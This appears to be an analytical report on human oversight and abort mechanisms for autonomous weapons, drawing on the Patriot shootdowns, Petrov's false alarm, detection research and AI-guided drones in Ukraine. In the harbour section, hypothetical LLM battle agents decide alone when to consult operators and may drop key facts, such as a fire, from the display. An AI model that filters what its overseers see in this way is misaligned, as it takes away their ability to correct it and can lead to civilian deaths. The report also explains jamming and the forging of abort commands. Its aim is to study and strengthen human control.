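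Hawley still supports automation against mass missile attacks, which would overwhelm people. For other uses, he wants crews to train on difficult cases instead of memorised drills, so that they learn from experience to recognise when the system is wrong. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

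Crews with other air defence systems have made similar mistakes. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some of them systemic. A volley of Houthi drones and cruise missiles from Yemen had arrived earlier than expected, which put more strain on the crew and their equipment.

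### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007, a computerised, twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla.

According to one of the first reports, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), the gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of shells around the firing position until its two 250-round magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Another, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007), raised the possibility that a software glitch was to blame.

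The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament a different account four days after the accident. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports him saying that the burst lasted one-eighth of a second and came immediately after technicians finished repairing the gun. The gun stood in a line of eight, spaced 20 metres apart. The two accounts cannot both be right, because the gun would have had to fire 4,000 shells a second to empty two full magazines in one-eighth of a second.

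The cause was also in dispute. That December, the soldiers' union demanded that the army withdraw all similar weapons until independent experts had certified them as safe, according to Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007). In January 2008, Lekota announced that a military board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The board and the police ruled out software and negligence, the technology news site ITWeb reported, and a technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. The official explanation is the best supported, since the board identified the broken part and the police investigated separately. On that evidence, the accident is a poor example of software choosing the wrong targets.

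How long the gun fired matters as much as why it fired. If it took many seconds to empty its magazines, a cut-off switch within reach might have saved lives, but if the burst lasted one-eighth of a second, no override would have helped because no one could have reacted in time. Only precautions could have helped then, such as a solid block to keep the barrels from turning towards the other guns, or a test of the repaired gun without ammunition.

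### How much harm a runaway weapon can do

Scharre's central argument is that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on both how often it fails and how much damage it could do before someone stops it, which he calls its damage potential. Damage potential rises with the power of the warhead, the speed of attacks, the supply of ammunition, the area the weapon can reach and the time people need to correct a failure.

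He compares four anti-radar weapons that might all use the same faulty software. The HARM, a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, flies for only about four and a half minutes, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can attack only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone that needs approval for each shot could make a second mistake only if its operator approved another target. Only a reusable drone that needs no approval could have a runaway failure.

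Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one captures much of his argument:

wrong attacks = rate of wrong attacks × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a ship's gun starts making one wrong attack every 10 seconds. Its supervisor takes 50 seconds to realise that something is wrong, 20 to decide what to do and 10 to stop the gun. In those 80 seconds, the gun makes eight wrong attacks. If the gun must stop after three attacks and wait for someone to renew its authorisation, it makes only three.

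The limit works even if the supervisor notices nothing, but only until someone renews the authorisation. A supervisor who renews it without checking the first three targets allows three more. The limit is also a danger in a real attack. If ten missiles are approaching, the gun will stop after the third until a person renews the authorisation, while the other seven keep coming.

In a complicated system, operators can take much longer than 50 seconds to notice a malfunction. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a repair tag hid one indicator light and another light failed. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A weapon that made one wrong attack every 10 seconds would make 48 in eight minutes, if its ammunition lasted.

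The number of wrong attacks grows if many weapons share a fault. Twenty of these guns failing together would make 160 wrong attacks in 80 seconds, or 60 with the limit. Scharre argues that people offer some protection, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. The Patriot cases weaken this argument a little, because the Army had taught all its crews to trust the system, so their mistakes were not independent. Still, Scharre notes that the crews regained control after each shootdown, and he believes a Patriot that nobody could stop might have destroyed many more aircraft. The conditions behind the Tornado's loss, a broad missile profile and an identification failure, could easily have recurred.

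An autonomous weapon with a large damage potential may still do less harm overall if it fails rarely. For example, a weapon that makes eight wrong attacks per failure causes fewer wrong attacks on average than one that makes a single wrong attack per failure, if it fails a tenth as often. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon may fail less often than one under human control, but he worries that its rare failures could be catastrophic, for example by killing large numbers of friendly troops or escalating a crisis. He also doubts that armed forces can estimate such small probabilities. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's internal estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

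### Ways to stop a weapon, and how they fail

Designers can shorten the delay or limit what the weapon can do during it. Each of the main mechanisms has its own weaknesses.

| Mechanism | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cut-off | A person disconnects the power or the firing circuit by hand | Nobody is close enough, or it is too dangerous to approach |
| Software command | An operator sends an order to stop | The link is down, the software has frozen, or an enemy controls it |
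| Self-deactivation | The weapon makes itself unable to attack after a set time or when it detects a fault | The time is too long, or its checks miss the fault |
| Self-destruction | The weapon blows itself up after a set time or on a signal | The charge fails and leaves a live munition, or it explodes near people |
| Preset limits | The weapon may attack only within a certain time and area, and only so many times | The limits are too loose, or a wrong clock or position reading defeats them |

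A physical cut-off is the most dependable of these for a weapon with its crew beside it, because it doesn't rely on the software. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that Patriot crews could disable their system by hand to prevent further shootdowns, but nobody can do this to a drone hundreds of kilometres away.

Self-deactivation and preset limits need no communications link, so they are valuable for weapons that fly out of contact. But switching off when a fault is detected gives little protection if the software is working correctly in conditions it wasn't designed for, because the weapon detects no fault. A limit on the number of attacks helps here, since it applies whether or not anything seems wrong. An area limit can fail if an enemy feeds the weapon a false position, so that it attacks a village while its software places it over an empty valley.

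Several mechanisms are safer than one only if the same event can't disable them all. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, which had 13 backup generators. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the generators. A weapon has the same weakness if one computer chooses the targets, counts the attacks and receives the order to stop. A separate counter wired into the firing circuit would still work if that computer failed.

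C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, combines an automatic safeguard with a human one. Its software marks the area around friendly aircraft as off limits. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way before authorising the gun to fire. Scharre considers this combination the best arrangement when there is time for it.

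Operators can't add most of these protections during a battle. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and proposes that the military certify these design choices before it awards a contract.

Crews also need to know what each control does. Standby was a sensible safeguard for the Patriots, but it depended on the battalion's officer knowing that ending it would amount to an order to fire. The label "ready" was misleading on a control that could launch a missile by itself. A screen that displayed "launcher will fire immediately" might have prevented the second shootdown.

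When nobody understands a fault, commanders may have to stop using every weapon of that type. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily there were no more missiles to shoot down.

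## How can operators prepare to intervene in events nobody foresaw?

An event is unforeseen if a weapon's designers did not test for it and its commander did not expect it, and the weapon is working as built. The event may have been foreseeable, but nobody foresaw it, so no test, preset limit or order covers it. The tractor half hidden by a hedge is a simple example. In harder cases, the software identifies every object correctly, but an event has changed why those objects are there.

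### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known case is Petrov's, which did not involve an autonomous weapon. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, which could raise an alarm but not launch anything. A siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a screen. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches and changed the alert to "missile strike".

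Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. But Petrov knew things that the algorithm did not use:

- The satellites also transmitted a visual picture, and it did not confirm a launch.
- He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely even in a tense year.
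- The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were a known problem.

Two of his other reasons were weaker. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but Physics Today notes that ground radar would have picked up an attack minutes later than the satellites, so the lack of a radar detection proved little at first. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks, though a real launch should have passed them too.

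Petrov phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. According to Podvig, the alarm had apparently gone automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it, though in some versions of the story he kept the alarm from his superiors. He then waited about 23 minutes to find out whether he was right. Thirty years later, he put the odds that night at 50-50. According to TIME, investigators took six months to trace the alarm to sunlight on clouds.

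Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. Podvig explains that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before firing back. Several command centres stood between Petrov and any decision. On a warning alone, Soviet leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command, which prepared the communications network to carry a launch order. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. In an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he wrote that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

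### What one correct decision can prove

The case proves that a person can use knowledge the software lacks to catch an error that every automatic check has missed, but it is weak evidence of how often people manage this. The Soviet alarms that Podvig described were all false, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have had a perfect record. Nobody knows whether Petrov would have recognised a real attack that began with five missiles.

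In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. Podvig writes that Soviet operators generally thought their warning systems unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly. By contrast, the Patriot crews who fired in 2003 had learned to trust their system. The difference may be due more to what each group had learned about its machines than to any general quality of human judgement.

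Petrov may also have been partly lucky. He told The Washington Post that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" (quoted by the National Security Archive). *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) distinguishes beliefs that are true by luck from those that rest on a reliable method. A soldier who concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him may be right, but the method is poor, because the charity helps combatants too. By this standard, Petrov's point about the five missiles was a reason that other officers could learn and test, unlike his gut feeling.

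An armed force can therefore teach part of what Petrov did by training operators to look for an independent sensor and to ask whether the enemy behaviour on the screen makes sense. It is less certain that they would then speak up. Petrov believed his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have passed the alarm on as real.

### The case for letting people back in

Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, a law student, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* that states should build "reentry" pathways into autonomous weapons so that a commander can take back control. They assume that states will eventually field fully autonomous weapons, after confirming that these can comply with the law of war. But they argue that even such a weapon may meet a rare situation in which a person can see an unusual factor missing from its data.

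They use Petrov as their example and write that he averted a nuclear war. That claim goes further than Podvig's evidence supports, but their argument only requires a case in which a person had relevant information that the computer didn't use.

The pathway is useful only if operators are willing to use it. States will adopt these weapons because they process more information than people can, faster and more accurately. Jensen and Sharp expect operators to doubt their own judgement for that reason, and to doubt it more as the weapons improve. So they want armed forces to explicitly encourage intervention when circumstances call for it, though they would also penalise unjustified interventions.

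Jensen and Sharp expect the weapon to judge better than the person in most cases and worse in a few, but it is hard to tell these cases apart. An operator who sees something odd may have spotted a factor the weapon missed, or may have misunderstood what the weapon is doing, and Jensen and Sharp offer no test for deciding which. One reasonable test is whether the operator can name a relevant fact that the weapon has not taken into account, and Petrov could name several.

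### Three ways to set a trigger

| Method | Who or what recognises the event | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conditions, written beforehand | The weapon or its crew, using a list | The event is on the list and someone or something can detect it | The event is not on the list |
| A request from the weapon | Software that detects unfamiliar input | The input looks unlike the training data | Familiar objects appear in a strange situation, or nobody answers |
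| Open discretion | The operator | The operator knows something the weapon doesn't | The operator notices nothing, hesitates or guesses wrong |

Fixed conditions for intervening are the easiest to test before deployment, and a weapon can apply some of them without a link to its operator. They also spare the operator from working out a policy during an attack. But a list of such conditions can't include an event that nobody foresaw.

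The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel, shows how a request for human help can work. It crosses the ocean by itself, but a remote operator takes over when it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision (Devitt, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2023). A weapon that sends such requests also needs a rule for what to do if no answer comes. Holding fire is usually the safest rule for an attack on a fixed target, but it could be the worst choice against an incoming missile.

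Only discretion could in principle cover everything, but an order to "intervene if necessary" doesn't help the operator recognise when intervention is necessary. The methods work best together. Fixed conditions can handle known dangers, requests can draw attention to some others, and any operator can have the authority to suspend an attack for a reason not on any list.

### How software detects unfamiliar input

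Out-of-distribution detection means identifying inputs that fall outside the range of data the software learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common approaches, which both score each input and flag it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

One approach uses the software's confidence. An image classifier gives each category it knows a raw score *z*, then converts the scores into probabilities:

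probability of category *k* = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^z over all known categories)

If the highest probability is low, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar. But the probabilities must add up to 100% across the known categories, so an unfamiliar object can still receive a high one. Suppose a classifier knows only "attack boat" and "fishing boat", and a floating shed gets raw scores of 6 and 1. The classifier reports an attack boat with 99.3% confidence, because the formula measures only how much better one known category fits than the other and cannot return "neither". Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane.

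The other approach measures how far the features that the software extracts from an image are from those of the training images. This fails if the software never learned the features that would set the new object apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they tested whether this kind of method could pick out dogs, it scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

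Enemies can exploit both weaknesses with decoys. Devitt describes a ground robot that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as an enemy truck with 95% confidence. Fog could also cause this mistake.

Recent tests show that detection is still unreliable. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs of things that resemble the categories in a standard image collection but belong to none of them. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar ones the detector also accepted.

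- The best combination of eight image classifiers and 21 detection methods accepted 64% of the unfamiliar images.
- The best practical method of any kind accepted 51%. It compared each image with thousands of labels, including lookalikes that a language model had suggested.
- On 11 older and mostly easier tests, the best results for one strong classifier ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%.
- When the researchers gave the software the correct names of all the unfamiliar things in advance, its error rate fell to 6%.

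The last result suggests that the software can already detect the differences, but people have to specify which ones it should look for, so this ability is little help in an event nobody foresaw.

These error rates would also affect the operator's workload. Suppose a harbour camera sees 1,000 familiar objects and ten unfamiliar ones a day. At the 51% error rate, it would send about 55 requests for help. Only five would concern unfamiliar objects, and the camera would miss the other five. An operator who gets ten needless requests for every useful one may soon stop reading them carefully.

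Detection isn't dependable even on easier images than the unusually hard ones Rozumnyi and colleagues chose. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 methods on images from an industrial sorting machine, with steady lighting and a plain blue background. They concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for objects very different from the training data. A military system, however, could combine cameras with radar and other sensors.

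Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that programs that locate objects in a scene can ignore unknown ones, and that standard tests obscure this. When a program ignores an object, the operator gets neither a request nor a symbol on the screen.

All these tests concern strange objects, so a detector could pass every one and still miss a strange situation. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as the start of a war, and comparing individual launch signals would not have revealed that.

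### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes that commanders make difficult decisions before deployment and record them in an advance control directive. The document would govern an autonomous system for a set period when nobody can intervene, either because events move too fast or because the system is out of contact. Devitt models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

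The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down fast engagements so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as months of undersea surveillance, so that people stayed attentive. They would use the results to write decision rules, trigger conditions and sequences of permitted actions. Once deployed, the system would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, act within the directive's limits and keep a record for the commander.

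Devitt lists nine kinds of content for a directive, including the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it is suitable for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. Planners must also consider when the system should do nothing, or help someone. For example, writing a directive requires them to decide in advance whether an uncrewed vessel that comes across a stranded boat should offer help and reveal its position.

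Devitt acknowledges medical evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. But Devitt argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few actions and has no preferences that might change.

That is an advantage in situations the planners considered, but dangerous in others. Doctors and relatives can use judgement when applying a medical directive, while a weapon out of contact has only its software. Its directive should at least state what the weapon does when the situation matches none of the listed scenarios. "Do not attack" is a sensible default for a munition searching a road, though an enemy who learned of it could try to look unusual to avoid attack.

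### Five triggers for a harbour

A navy protects a harbour with an automatic gun on a pier. Explosive drone boats have attacked before, so the gun fires on any small, fast boat that enters a closed zone without a transponder, a device that broadcasts a vessel's identity. An operator watches and can veto each target. The commander writes five triggers:

1. If another vessel or a swimmer comes within 200 metres of the target, suspend the attack.
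2. If the target stops or turns away, abort.
3. If the radar and the camera disagree, or one of them fails, hold fire and ask the operator.
4. If headquarters or the port authority reports civilian traffic or a ceasefire, suspend all attacks.
5. If the gun has attacked three targets in ten minutes, stop until the operator renews its authorisation.

One night, a fuel depot across the bay catches fire. Eight workers escape in a workboat with its transponder off and race towards the nearest lights, which are on the navy's pier.

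None of the triggers applies. The boat is alone and keeps coming, the radar and camera readings match, nobody has reported it, and it is the gun's first target. A detector of unfamiliar input would probably not raise an alert either, because small, fast boats are the input most familiar to the software. Unless the operator steps in, the gun will fire on the workers.

An operator with open discretion can look across the bay, connect the fire with the boat and veto the target. That connection is a good reason to intervene, because the gun's software doesn't take the fire into account, but it doesn't prove that the boat is harmless. An enemy could have started the fire to cover an attack, and the navy could lose a ship and its crew if the veto is wrong.

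The operator would have an easier decision if the crew had reacted to the fire before any boat appeared. The commander's orders assumed that no innocent person would have a reason to speed towards the pier at night. If the crew had that assumption in writing, the fire should have made them question it. They could then have switched the gun to require approval for every shot, turned a camera towards the depot and called the port authority.

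So the commander could add a sixth trigger that requires approval for each attack if an assumption behind the orders becomes doubtful. This trigger would work as well for an earthquake or a sinking ferry as for a fire. But it covers only the assumptions that somebody noticed and wrote down. It also slows the gun's response, which could be disastrous if ten drone boats arrived at once.

### Who interprets the written instructions?

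If the gun runs on simple code, programmers decide beforehand what "disagree" or "turns away" means. For example, the radar and camera might "disagree" when the positions they report differ by more than 50 metres. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, considers systems that would interpret such terms without preset definitions. These are AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that combine reports from many sensors and help to manage a battle. It is unclear how far armed forces have adopted them for this, but the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in everything from campaign planning to strikes.

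Such an agent can decide when to consult a person. Davidovic imagines one that has seen tree shade change the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. The next time, it might accept lower confidence, or send another sensor to look, without asking the operator. Davidovic argues that even if programmers write explicit rules for consulting a person, the language model will interpret what those rules require.

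That is too strong for some rules. The model doesn't have to interpret anything when a counter in the firing circuit stops the gun after three attacks, and Davidovic recommends safeguards of this kind. But the fourth harbour trigger depends on messages in ordinary language. If the port authority radios that "people are coming off the depot", an agent must decide whether this counts as a report of civilian traffic. A capable agent might connect the fire with the workboat, which simple code never could, but the same flexibility could lead it to treat the message as too vague to pass on. Because its memory changes with experience, it might also handle the same message differently on two nights, so a successful test before deployment would give limited reassurance.

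A person who approves or vetoes an attack still depends on what the system shows them. Davidovic gives the example of a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a solid alibi. The prosecutor decides to bring charges, but the officer's selection of evidence explains why an innocent person ends up in court. If the harbour agent treats the fire as irrelevant to defending the pier and leaves it off the display, the operator has full authority to veto the attack but no apparent reason to do so.

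The harbour crew can guard against this by looking out of the window, or by keeping one camera feed that the agent does not filter. A headquarters with hundreds of feeds has no equivalent check. Davidovic expects that its staff could supervise such an agent only through another AI tool, which would also have to do some interpreting.

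## Is there enough time and a working link to intervene?

The harbour operator who connects the fire with the workboat still has to veto the shot before the gun fires. If the target is faster or the weapon is farther away, an operator may judge the situation correctly but be unable to stop the shot.

### The time budget

An override works only if the time available is longer than the time needed:

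time available = distance left before the deadline ÷ speed

time needed = noticing + understanding + deciding + sending the command + the command taking effect

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 km away, and the ship must engage it by the time it is 5 km away. The missile covers those 20 km in 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 20 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

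The ship's air defences fire automatically unless a supervisor stops them. Suppose the supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice the alert, 12 to understand it and 8 to decide, and the command needs 1 second to arrive and 1 to take effect. That total of 25 seconds leaves 42 seconds to spare with the slower missile, but with the faster one the veto comes 5 seconds too late. If the ship had to wait for the supervisor's approval instead, the approval would take effect just as the faster missile hit.

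These response times are only illustrative, but measurements show which steps take longest. A person who has to press a button when a light comes on needs about a quarter of a second. Drivers in simulators typically need two or three seconds to take the wheel back from an automated car, though some take much longer. In both cases, people already know what to do. Working out what is happening takes far longer, and a better stop button would save a second or two at most. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, close to the time available for the slower missile, and still got it wrong. NATO's planners took more than 20 minutes to resolve their doubts about the Yugoslav convoy because they had to send another aircraft to look.

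Earlier detection would help more, but the curve of the Earth limits it. A radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 km away, however powerful the radar is. To give the supervisor 25 seconds against the faster missile, the ship would have to detect it at 30 km, which would require data from an aircraft or another ship. Waiting until the last safe moment to fire would also give the supervisor the full 20 seconds, but the ship would lose the chance of a second shot if the first missed.

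If none of this provides enough time, the supervisor has to decide before any missile appears whether to use automatic mode, in which directions and for how long.

### One supervisor, many weapons

The supervisor has even less time for each alert when several arrive together. Suppose six of the slower missiles appear at once, and the supervisor checks them one by one. Each check takes 23 seconds, plus 2 for the command, so the supervisor can finish only two in the 67 seconds available, and the ship fires at the other four without review. The supervisor could instead judge all six as a group, but then one mistake would apply to all of them.

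Loitering munitions produce alerts over a longer period. Researchers who study robot teams use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can supervise to a required standard. A rough upper limit is:

number of weapons = time between alerts from each weapon ÷ time to handle one alert

If each munition finds a possible target every ten minutes and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to check it, one supervisor can keep up with at most 20 munitions. But long delays would begin below that number, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, an alert waits about 15 seconds on average to be checked when there are ten munitions, but more than two minutes when there are 18. A munition that attacks unless someone stops it may have struck by then. The waits would be longer still if the supervisor's attention lapsed.

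*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from field exercises at US Army urban training sites, where one "swarm commander" directed ground robots and drones. The commander completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers the paper's title question with "Absolutely". That answer is fair for directing a swarm's missions, but the exercises don't show that one person could check a hundred separate attacks, because a swarm commander can assign tasks to groups of robots without looking at what each one sees.

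Armed forces have a strong reason to want each operator to control several drones. Most cheap drones still need one operator each, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute, so the number of operators limits how many drones can be used. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* says that in today's swarms a single operator controls several platforms, and that nobody has used such swarms at any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

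### Why links fail

If the weapon is far away, the operator also needs a link to it, usually by radio. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes three problems drone pilots can have with this link.

- Delay. Signals can lag by two to three seconds. In that time, a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres.
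- Jamming. An enemy broadcasts powerful radio noise on the frequencies that the drone uses. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones.
- Range. Hills, buildings and the horizon block radio signals. A relay can carry the signal around them, but crews don't always have one.

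Radio transmissions also reveal their source. An enemy who detects the operator's signal can aim artillery at the operator, and detecting the drone's signal warns the enemy of an attack. A drone that operates without radio avoids both problems. Shortly before a fatal attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia's new AI-enabled drones might evade conventional detection systems.

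Delay and jamming both reduce the time an operator has to abort an attack. A drone that locks onto a truck from 1 km away and flies at it at 100 km/h will hit it in 36 seconds. If a jammer covers the last 250 metres, no command can get through in the final 9 seconds. A 3-second delay then leaves the operator about 24 seconds to spot a problem and abort. If a larger jammer covers the whole approach, the operator can't abort after the drone locks on.

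### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine have responded to jamming with drones that can finish an attack without a link. CSIS describes how one widely used system, the VGI-9, works:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while watching its video and a reading of signal strength.
2. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out the other side.
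3. The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on.
4. The software flies the final approach. If the link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments. If not, the drone carries on.

According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%, so a crew may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come largely from people who make or use the systems, and part of the gain comes from reducing the skill pilots need. Even so, an army that gave up such drones to keep a link until impact would lose a large military advantage.

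The technology has spread quickly. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems and installed some of them in thousands of drones. According to the defence news site Trench Art, AI targeting came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, puts the range of these fixed-wing drones at 30 to 200 km. Analysts counted 130 strikes by them on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026.

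Most of these are not autonomous weapons, because a person picks the target before the software takes over. But if the link then fails, the operator can't call off the attack. CSIS notes that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions, but they can do this only while the link lasts. The software also sometimes plays a part in choosing the target. One pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he marks a point from two or three kilometres away, it adjusts the aim to the car.

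Some drones keep their link by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. The operator can then abort right up to impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. A Ukrainian pilot interviewed by Euromaidan Press expected these drones to become more common, and called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handles moving vehicles badly.

Russia has gone further and removed the person from the final choice of target. On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software chose the final target. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around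 a building and exploded nearby. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that it was one of a group of about six, that none was transmitting, and that they had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.

If that account is right, nobody could have aborted the attack after launch. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and from experts who examined the wreckage. Reporters saw the computing modules from two similar drones, but the published article does not show the drone that killed the three civilians. Even a working link might not have saved them, because people had deliberately sent the drone to a petrol station.

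Ukraine said in 2025 that a human must make any decision to strike. By the following summer, according to Meduza, its forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from these tests by late August.

### What the UN said about the Kargu-2 in Libya

News reports sometimes describe the Turkish Kargu-2 as the first autonomous drone to kill people, in Libya in 2020. They are based on United Nations (2021), a report by a panel investigating breaches of the UN arms embargo. The panel wrote that drones under remote control "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

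This passage supports less than the headlines claimed. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapon carried out which attack. The passage describes how the drones were programmed, but not whether any drone chose a target after losing its link or while flying without one. It records no specific death from a Kargu-2, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the report does not confirm that such systems killed anyone while operating autonomously. The panel based this part of its report on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media, so outsiders can't easily check it.

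The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous drone killed someone in 2020, though one may have. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because investigators could examine hardware and code.

### What should a weapon do when it loses its link?

Someone must decide this before launch, because the operator can't give instructions afterwards. The main options are:

| Behaviour | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
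|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Low, unless the weapon is heading for friendly troops | High if conditions may have changed or the software chooses the target |
| Hold fire and keep flying | The enemy can protect a target by jamming, and the weapon may run out of fuel | Low at first, but the weapon must come down somewhere |
| Return | The attack fails, and the enemy may follow the weapon back to its crew | Low on a clear route, higher if the weapon gets lost or crashes with a live warhead |
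| Self-destruct | The crew loses the weapon, and the enemy can destroy a whole wave by jamming it | Depends on what is underneath, and a failed charge leaves a live munition |

A weapon usually can't determine why it has lost its link. It may have flown behind a hill for two seconds or into an area that the enemy will jam all day. A short timer can prevent a brief interruption from triggering a return or self-destruction. Returning can also be difficult, because an enemy who jams the radio link may jam satellite navigation too. Some Ukrainian drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

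No single option suits a whole mission. If a pilot has just confirmed a tank and the drone will hit it in nine seconds, little is likely to change in that time, so continuing is usually reasonable. If the munition is still searching a road, continuing could mean an hour in which software chooses targets and no one can stop it. The crew could therefore program the drone in advance to hold fire if the link fails before lock-on, continue if it fails in the last few seconds before impact, and fly to an empty field if the link is still down after ten minutes. The VGI-9 already has a cruise mode that takes the drone through the jamming without choosing a target.

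A ship's air defences are less likely to lose their link to the operator, because the operator is on board and can use a cable, which is much harder for an enemy to cut off.

### How an enemy can exploit an abort command

If a weapon has an abort channel, an enemy can forge an abort command to stop an attack that should go ahead. The enemy can also block a genuine one so that a mistaken attack continues, for example against the weapon's own side.

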